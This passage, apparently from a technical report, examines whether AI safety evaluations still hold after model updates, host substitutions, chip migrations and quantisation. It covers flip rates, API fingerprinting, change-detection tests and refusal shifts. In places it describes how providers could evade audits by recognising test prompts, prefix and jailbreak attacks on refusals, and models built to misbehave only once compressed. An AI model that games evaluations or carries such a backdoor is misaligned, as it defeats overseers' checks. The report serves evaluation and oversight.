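Real updates can produce many negative flips, which are questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 in the same way for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all items were negative flips. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases of small open models, most of them from the same family. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 8.2 percentage points higher than Qwen2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, yet it got 274 of the 999 questions that Qwen2 had answered correctly wrong. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Qwen3 missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

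Some of the losses on MMLU-Pro were probably lucky guesses that did not recur, since Qwen2 answered only a third of the questions correctly. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate real changes from this noise by asking each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. A change counted only if it exceeded the variation expected between repeated answers. For an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, asking each question only once per version missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. These percentages are approximate, because the paper gives 426 changed questions for this pair in one place and figures that add up to 591 in another. For an update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, chance could explain the number of losses.

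Evaluators could save time by retesting only the items likely to flip, but the warning signs that Sheng and Lu studied cannot yet replace a full retest. These signs included the new model's confidence in its answer and how much the two versions' output probabilities differed. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and comparisons between versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code, but no sign was best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, ranking items by confidence rated a negative flip as riskier than another item 82–85% of the time among answers that had been right before, but only 59–63% of the time among all answers. Guessing would score 50%. The method also needs the models' internal probabilities, which outside testers of a commercial model may not have.

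### Training an update to keep old answers

Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. Yan and colleagues proposed a method in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which adds a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = L_CE + λ L_PC

L_CE penalises wrong answers in the usual way, L_PC penalises departures from the old model, and λ sets the balance between them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes one version, in which L_PC for each training example is (α + β·1[old model right]) × D, where D is the squared distance between the two models' raw scores for the possible answers. α pushes the new model to match the old one on every example, and β adds weight to the examples that the old model got right.

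MUSCLE adapts this idea to language models. When a new base model arrives, the developer trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each task. Training pulls the adapter towards the new model's predictions wherever it predicts the next piece of text correctly, and towards the old model's wherever it doesn't. On HellaSwag, this cut negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 by about 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10% of items, and raised accuracy to 79.53%.

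The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, two small Microsoft models, it reduced negative flips on school mathematics by only 2% and lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. This is a serious limitation for successor models, which developers build to be much more capable.

Later methods also balance new performance against preserving old answers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) preserves the gap between an image classifier's preferred answer and the alternatives, but the classifier may then learn new categories less well. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets a model that works with images decline unanswerable questions. It does not change the model's answers, and it sets the threshold for declining according to how many correct answers would be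 lost.

None of these methods distinguishes old behaviour that should be kept from old behaviour that should change. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the old model may pass on its biases. It could pass on dangerous answers in the same way, so a safety team would have to apply the penalty only to behaviour it had judged safe. Positive-congruent training was designed to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* notes that this training does not address losses of robustness, so resistance to attack needs separate treatment.

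### One flip on a dangerous request

Suppose the 1,000 items in the table are dangerous requests, and a model passes by refusing. The update raises the refusal rate from 90% to 92%: the new version refuses 60 requests that the old one answered, but answers 40 that the old one refused. If one of those 40 answers gives usable instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, refusing 60 more requests for insults does not make up for it. Testers would need to weight requests by the harm an answer could do, or set a separate limit on negative flips for each type of request. For the worst types, that limit could be zero.

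New failures can also get past protections that the developer designed for the old ones. A filter tuned to catch the 100 requests that the old version answered might miss the 40 new ones.

In a dangerous-capability test, the 60 gains are the concern. If the items are hacking tasks, the new version can complete 60 that the old one could not. A low negative flip rate would not be reassuring, because it counts only the tasks that the old version could complete and the new one cannot.

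Published comparisons of refusals across model versions differ in their results. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often by default than earlier versions, while a newer Qwen model refused more. Fewer refusals are not necessarily worse, because a model can give a safe answer instead of refusing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Unsafe responses on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, stayed below 0.12%, and over-refusal rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%. The paper concludes that one snapshot represents the safety profile of models with similar safety training reasonably well. This is useful evidence for carrying over a general finding about a family of models, but the figures are averages, which can hide changes on particular requests.

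A small drop in a model's refusal rate matters more when people can repeat a request. Suppose an update lowers the chance that M refuses a certain request from 99.9% to 99%. A tester who asks each version once will see two refusals about 99% of the time. If attempts are independent, someone who asks 100 times has about a 10% chance of getting at least one answer from the old version and a 63% chance from the new one. Tests of the most dangerous requests should therefore repeat each request many times.

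Even a test with no flips leaves some doubt. If the new version refuses all 900 requests that the old one refused, testers can be 95% confident that the true negative flip rate is below about 0.33%. This bound holds only if the 900 are a random sample of the requests the old version would refuse in use, so it may not apply to attackers, who choose their requests deliberately.

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the technology company Cisco updates filters that block attacks on language models. They warn that a retrained filter can also behave unexpectedly, for example by blocking requests it used to allow. For urgent fixes, Cisco's analysts write rules that match particular text patterns. The effect of such a rule is much easier to check than that of retraining, and the analysts test the rules against stored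 prompts before release.

Cisco also keeps several fixed versions of its filters available. It can run a new version in the background, compare its decisions with the current version's, and switch back if the new version causes problems. An AI developer could do the same with M and count flips on real requests before any user sees the new answers. This would catch flips that the original test items missed, but only on the kinds of request that arrive during the trial.

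## Can outsiders tell whether the model in service is the one that was evaluated?

A developer can run the evaluated model and the one in service side by side, but regulators, customers and academics usually have only the model's name, a published evaluation and the model's answers. To rely on the evaluation, they need a *chain of custody*, a checkable link from the published result to the system people use. Two audits in 2026 searched AI companies' public documents for such a link, and neither found a complete one.

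### What AI companies disclose

*Silent Updates*, by Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. The nine are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The study also covers seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, which run other developers' models for customers.

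One rater used public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about each company. The hosts had four questions of their own. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. If every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample. The companies averaged 44% of the available points.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
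|---|---|
| Model identifiers that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| An identifier that the company documents as fixed to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to trace a response back to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 of 9 |

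Most of these companies publish substantial safety results, but outsiders cannot connect them to the system in service. Chatbot users know even less than API customers, because none of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses.

Abraham and Bucknall measured public disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that a company lacks internal records. A second rater might also have scored some questions differently. The zero in the last row is more reliable than the totals, since a single counterexample would have disproved it.

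*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached the same conclusion about 13 providers, seven of them developers and six of them hosts. It also reports four small tests of live systems:

- whether a model steers users away from a risky request without refusing it
- whether DeepSeek V3 behaves differently at different endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address)
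- whether a single deployment behaves differently in different languages
- whether answers change over 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness

Behaviour could vary in each of these respects. The researchers could not tell what caused the variation, because no public record linked the systems to a specific evaluated version.

### One name, several systems

DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Its release notes list ten releases under that name over 19 months, so customers who read the notes could follow the changes. But a safety result for "deepseek-chat" that gives no date could describe any of the ten.

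Even a detailed safety report can leave out which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's 40-page GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to specifying this. It states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

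Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed identifiers are practical in a commercial service. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

Hosts can also compress the models they serve. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that developers commonly evaluate a model at full precision and apply the result to the compressed version with little rechecking.

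A matching version number may not be enough to show that the model in service is the one that was evaluated. *The Name Is Not the Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two routes to Google's Gemini that reported the same version but behaved differently. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged system prompt, while no refusals on the other route did. A caller couldn't tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer of the service had supplied it.

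### Referential security

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, propose that every safety claim should refer to a system that other people can identify. They describe an identifier *i* as resolving to a configuration *s* in a context *c*:

r(i; c) = s

The configuration is the whole deployed system, from the weights to the chips. The context includes the time, the region and the user's account. An identifier is stable if it resolves to the same configuration in every context where people want to use the claim, and the claim is then *bound*. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*. It may be true of the system that evaluators tested, but nobody can tell which system that was.

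For example, "M refuses requests for help with biological weapons" is unbound if M is an alias. A regulator who later gets a dangerous answer from M can't tell whether the evaluation was wrong or the developer changed the system. Binding the claim would let the regulator check whether it is true.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed identifier they could find, OpenAI's "system_fingerprint". OpenAI returned this code with API responses and advised developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the underlying system had changed. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent the same prompt repeatedly to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 codes. The dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 was the most stable, yet it returned 37 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of responses. The alias gpt-4.1 returned 223 different codes. OpenAI has since marked the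 field as deprecated.

These codes are useless for tying a safety claim to a model, and a change in the code doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and a large service may run one set of weights on many differently configured machines. Outsiders have to test the model's answers to find out whether its behaviour changed.

### Testing a model through its API

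Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, collecting several answers to each. The test then measures how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are answers to the same prompt from the trusted copy, *q* and *q*′ are answers from the API, and E means the average. The function *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or word fragment. If both samples come from the same model, the expected result is zero. The tester repeatedly shuffles the two samples together and recalculates the result to find out how large it could be by chance.

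In trials with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, while limiting false alarms to 5%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could also detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to the prompts. Training a Llama model on computer code changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not learn of the work before publication. The results are too old to describe these companies'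 endpoints today, but they show that a model could be changed substantially and still be offered under the same name.

The method needs a trusted copy of the model, and outsiders have none for a closed model such as GPT-5. They can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. This may show that the model has changed since their first test, but not whether that test reached the evaluated version. Evaluators could help by storing a model's answers to a set of test prompts when they examine it before release.

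Later methods make frequent checks affordable. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the letter "x" and requests a reply of one token, or word fragment. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

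Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. They found no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked. The two studies cover different periods, but this result suggests that OpenAI's many fingerprint codes may partly reflect differences between machines that barely affect the answers.

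Most APIs don't return probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method that uses only the text of the answers. A model gives each possible token a score *z* and chooses token *i* with probability

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

where τ is the "temperature", a setting that controls randomness. Near zero temperature, the model almost always chooses the token with the highest score, and a small change to the weights rarely alters that choice. But if two tokens are tied for the highest score, the model alternates between them, and even a tiny change can break the tie. The researchers look for prompts that produce such ties, which they call border inputs, and check whether the model still alternates.

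Researchers found border inputs for about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one of these cases, Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one, as its public changelog confirmed.

A reseller of model access, or relay, may charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this by asking for a random number, letter or colour, because models differ in how often they pick each answer. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the distribution of answers with that from a trusted endpoint. The test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, including pairings within the same family.

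| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost | A main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A trusted copy or earlier answers | Less than $1 per audit | Weak on small changes in precision |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities, which 23% of endpoints on one large gateway returned | $0.14 a year for hourly checks, at GPT-4.1 prices | Misses changes that affect only later tokens |
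| Border inputs | The first token of each answer | $2.20 a year for hourly checks, at GPT-4.1 prices | Fails if the API hides the first tokens the model produces |
| Random-choice questions | A trusted endpoint | $0.003–0.048 per audit, after the reference answers are stored | Can flag changed settings as well as changed models |

### False alarms and evasion

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour on an unchanged model, would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore set much stricter rules. Their probability method reported a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. With border inputs, an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will give the same answer to all three requests a quarter of the time. To avoid mistaking this for a change, the researchers averaged over five prompts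 where they could and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

Other alarms correctly detect a change, but the change is harmless. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text. Miao and colleagues found that a small change of settings could trigger an alarm for some models even though the weights were the same. Their test cannot distinguish a substituted model from a new system prompt or an added search tool. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports better results. Small changes in temperature did not trigger its test, and neither did comparing two runs of the same model at the same precision. Whether the test could detect lower precision depended on the model and the questions.

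Dishonest providers can also try to evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how they might recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or mix genuine answers with a substitute's. Mixing raises the cost of detection. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* estimates the number of queries an auditor needs as

m* = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one of its answers gives it away, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. If a provider diverts 10% of requests, 30% of the substitute's answers are recognisable and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of failure, the auditor needs about 100 queries. The formula doesn't help if the provider can recognise the auditor. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some test prompts public, so that anyone can repeat the check, and rotating a private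 set that providers can't prepare for.

A more basic weakness for safety is that these tests mostly use harmless prompts. Suppose the developer of M loosens a separate filter that acts only on requests about weapons. M's reply to "x" and its choice of a random colour would stay the same. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards are unchanged, and outsiders would need to include dangerous requests in their tests. An alarm shows that the evaluation may be out of date, but not whether the system has become more dangerous.

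### Terms of service

Outsiders may also lack permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service or have broader clauses that might cover it. Cohere prohibits benchmarking explicitly, although it earned the highest percentage score for disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to develop competing products. These clauses might not apply to an independent safety test, but a cautious researcher might not take the risk. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports cited benchmarking among its concerns.

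Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. But if testers had to give notice beforehand, a provider could prepare for the test, and a ban on commercial purposes could exclude the paid auditors a certification scheme would depend on.

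### Why providers update without notice

Providers often have good reasons to change a system quickly, such as responding to new ways around their safeguards, replacing hardware, managing heavy demand or trying an update on a few users before releasing it to everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI took four days to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The model kept the same name throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had, and researchers couldn't tell whether their earlier findings still applied.

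An identifier need not delay a fix, because software can assign one automatically when an engineer installs the change. Swanda and colleagues explain that Cisco leaves released versions of its filters unchanged, so its engineers can put an urgent patch into service immediately without affecting the versions customers already use. The explanation of the change and any new tests can follow later.

The need to keep filters secret is a stronger objection, since a detailed description could help attackers get around them. But the provider could publish a filter's version number, the date it took effect and a hash of its files without revealing how it works. For a short text such as a system prompt, the provider should add secret random data before hashing it, or an attacker could test guesses against the hash. Attackers would still learn that something had changed, but this would help them little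 because they can already discover many changes by retrying their attacks.

OpenAI's fingerprint codes show that one identifier for the whole system would change too often to be useful. A separate identifier for each layer would let a customer see that a provider had moved M to another machine but kept the same weights and filters. The provider could return these identifiers with each response. This approach would also work when different users receive different versions.

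Private logs could record the details that the public identifiers omit. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could produce sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. A regulator with access to dated logs could identify both versions without publishing the filter's design.

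Even with these measures, providers could still have reasons to stay silent. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to object to the cost of compliance, greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. A host that secretly uses a cheaper model has an obvious reason to object, and it could return the expensive model's identifier and falsify its logs. Outside tests might expose a crude substitution, but ruling out a careful one would require evidence that the provider cannot forge, such as attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is running.

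## Does a new chip or new serving software change what a model does?

The same weights can give different answers on different chips, and even on the same chip when it is busier, so proof that a provider is running the evaluated weights would not show that the model behaves as it did in the evaluation. Most of these differences are random noise, but some change how often a model fails. A developer moving to a new chip has to be able to tell noise from a real change.

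### How rounding changes an answer

Computers round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is slightly less precise than three significant digits.

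A model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token. To save time, a chip splits each list, adds the parts in parallel and combines the subtotals. The split depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out the operation. The serving software picks kernels to suit the chip's design, the number of chips sharing the model and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) add in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that NVIDIA's circuits for multiplying matrices round in undocumented ways that differ between chip generations. An update to a driver or software library can also change the arithmetic, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

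These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two runs of the same model on the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero the model always picks the more likely token, so the two answers continued with different words. Each token depends on those before it, so one changed word can lead a long chain of reasoning to a different conclusion.

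Cooper and colleagues measured how often this is likely to happen. A token changes only if moving to another chip shifts the gap between the two leading tokens' scores by more than the gap itself. If the chance of this is *p* for each token, the chance that an answer of *L* tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If *p* is 0.3%, roughly what their measurements imply for BF16, the chance is 59% for a 300-token answer and 95% for a 1,000-token answer. Higher precision makes changes rarer but does not eliminate them, because some gaps are smaller than any rounding error.

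### Measurements across chips and batch sizes

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported sending a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

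The chip had not changed, and the company traced the variation to batch size, which rises and falls with the number of other people using the service. It wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A different chip or software version could still give different answers.

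Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, at temperature zero in 12 set-ups that combined two types of NVIDIA chip (the L40S and A100), two or four chips per model, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. On the mathematics test AIME'24, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, which is fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, it fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

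Cooper and colleagues ran three models on the A100, L40S and newer H100. Depending on the model and the test, 31–100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the chips. They then wrote kernels that always add numbers in the same order and use only arithmetic that every chip performs identically. With these kernels, the linear layers, which do most of the calculation, gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three chips. Only one problem in all their tests still produced different text, because of an operation they had not rewritten. Their method was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the 32-bit method that Yuan and colleagues proposed. They tested only NVIDIA chips, so a move from a GPU to a TPU would need separate evidence.

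A model's outputs are easier to reproduce exactly when the chip stays the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results for identical inputs when the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips all stay fixed, although batch size can still affect the results. Variation can come from the kernels (the programs that run the model's calculations on the chip) and also from the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results, which can change what the kernels receive, as *Vosti* (2026) points out.

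Few commercial services guarantee repeatable answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing repeatable answers could slow every request in its batch, cutting the system's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a faster method that fills each batch to a fixed size.

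Even repeatability would not be enough to carry an evaluation over from one system to another. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that two systems can each repeat their own answers perfectly and still give different answers from each other.

### Random variation and systematic shifts

If rounding makes some answers better and others worse, the effects tend to cancel over many runs. Yuan and colleagues tested this with random sampling instead of temperature zero. When they averaged 16 runs per problem, the small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across set-ups. With 64 runs, the standard deviation fell to 0.37 points, and it also fell for the other three models.

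A systematic shift does not cancel. If a new chip changes the true failure rate by *b*, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error from ignoring the change of chip is

b² + σ²/n

where *n* is the number of independent runs. A hundred runs reduce the random part of the error, σ/√n, to a tenth of its original size, but leave *b* unchanged. More runs therefore make a shift easier to see but do not remove it.

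At temperature zero, rounding can also cause a lasting change in how a system responds to a single request. The new system might always answer a dangerous request that the old one always refused. Testers should rerun any such request on both systems.

### The faults that degraded Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes systematic faults in a commercial service. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and its internal standards require equivalent results on all three. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse:

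- From 5 August, the service sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how the service shared out its workload raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- On 25 August, engineers misconfigured the TPU servers. Claude occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious errors in computer code.
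- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens on TPUs. They removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but it had been hiding a fault in the TPU compiler, the program that translates their code into instructions for the chip. The fault could make the service drop the most probable token.

The compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, so a test on a lightly loaded server could pass even if the service failed under heavy load. Turning debugging tools on or off could also make the fault appear or disappear.

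The misrouting also affected users unevenly, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to have follow-up questions sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. An average over all requests understates the effect on those users.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group before a change, but these checks missed the problem. The company blames noisy evaluations and Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

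The postmortem is about quality and does not report that Claude's safeguards failed. But a fault that drops the most probable token could drop the first word of a refusal, and evaluators who tested the model only on GPUs could not have noticed it.

OpenAI's Codex team investigated reports that its programming tool had become worse. It found several smaller issues and changes in behaviour, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

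### Lower-precision weights

Compressing a model to lower precision, also called quantisation, changes its weights. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small chat models and their compressed copies on the same prompts. An automated judge's verdict differed between the original and the 8-bit copy on 3–10% of harmful requests, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rates did not shift significantly.

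Two of the three models Kaya tested behaved differently at 4 bits than at 16 bits, and they changed in opposite directions. In one test, the user tried to bypass refusals by supplying the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content for 18.0% of requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits but only 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its judgement had not improved. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

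To find the cause, Kaya made copies with artificial errors of the same size as the rounding errors. Random or shuffled errors had almost no effect on average. With the real errors applied at half their size, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 5.8 percentage points fewer jailbreak prompts, while a standard measure of its language ability hardly changed. The pattern of errors in a particular copy seems to determine the shift, so testers can't predict it from the number of bits. Another 4-bit format did not shift either of the two affected models.

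Checking a compressed model's general quality can miss a large drop in how often it refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, quality scores fell by less than two percentage points or rose, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.5 points higher on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate was 68 points lower.

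The two studies do not agree about every model. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B with a method called AWQ reduced refusals by 23 points in Kadadekar's tests but caused no significant shift on Kaya's jailbreak prompts. The studies used different prompts and different compressed copies. Both relied mainly on AI judges and tested models with no more than about 7 billion weights, so their percentages may not apply to frontier models. Still, *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research that also found that compression can weaken or strengthen refusals. Kaya also cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that an attacker can design a model to behave well until someone compresses it.

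Neither study tested dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Compression is unlikely to give a model knowledge it lacked, so a finding that M could not complete a dangerous task is more likely to carry over to a compressed copy than a finding that M refused to. But if M scored poorly because it refused some of the tasks, a compressed copy that refuses less could score higher.

### An equivalence test for a new chip

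The fictional developer of M can test a chip migration by sending the same prompts to M on accelerators A and B and comparing each pair of answers. Everything else should stay the same, including easily overlooked details such as the current date, which Llama 3.2 puts in its instructions. Cooper and colleagues found that running a comparison over two days could make answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts differ when they would otherwise have matched.

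The developer also needs to compare A with itself, at the batch sizes used in service, to measure how much variation is normal. It can then use the comparison of A with B to check whether B adds a shift. Both comparisons should use the live service's settings and cover the whole path from a user's request to the final text. Comparing only M's token scores would miss a fault like the one in Anthropic's token selection, which occurred after the model had calculated its scores.

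The developer must set the largest acceptable shift before seeing any results. Kaya used 5 percentage points and called two versions equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lay entirely within that margin. This is stricter than finding no significant difference. For Llama-3.2-3B with a supplied opening, Kaya's own labels gave an estimated shift of 0.7 points, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, so those labels did not establish equivalence.

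For a margin *m*, the number of prompts the developer needs is roughly

N = (2.93/m)² × d

where *d* is the share of prompts on which the verdict differs between the two chips. This gives a system with no true shift an 80% chance of passing, and one whose true shift equals the margin at most a 5% chance. Rare failures need far more data:

| What the developer wants to establish | Assumption | Approximate sample |
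|---|---|---|
| The refusal rate has shifted by less than 5 points | Verdicts differ on 10% of prompts | 340 prompts on each chip |
| The refusal rate has shifted by less than 1 point | Verdicts differ on 10% of prompts | 8,600 prompts on each chip |
| The failure rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% | An 80% chance of detecting it, with 5% false alarms | 23,500 answers from each chip |
| Failures on B are rarer than 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence | No failures appear in the test | 30,000 answers from B |

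A margin of 5 points is far too wide for the most dangerous requests. The test would also need a varied set of prompts, rather than a few repeated thousands of times, because the new chip might fail only on long inputs or in certain languages. The developer could make the test more sensitive by adding requests that M only just refuses, since small changes are most likely to affect those.

If most long answers are worded differently after the move to accelerator B (change (c)), that would be normal and no reason to reject the move. If the failure rates stay within their margins, the evaluations of M can reasonably carry over to B. The developer should keep testing the live service, because a later software update could introduce a new fault.

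**Change (b), compression.** The developer should expect a systematic shift until tests rule one out, and should test the exact compressed file it will release. The tests should include more than ordinary harmful requests, because Kaya's compressed Qwen2.5-3B complied more often when given the start of a compliant reply, but not when given jailbreak prompts alone. The developer should therefore repeat the refusal and safeguard tests in full. A smaller sample of the dangerous-capability tests may be enough if M scored well below the level of concern. If the developer compresses M and moves it to B at the same time, it should test the two changes together.

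### What cheaper chips change

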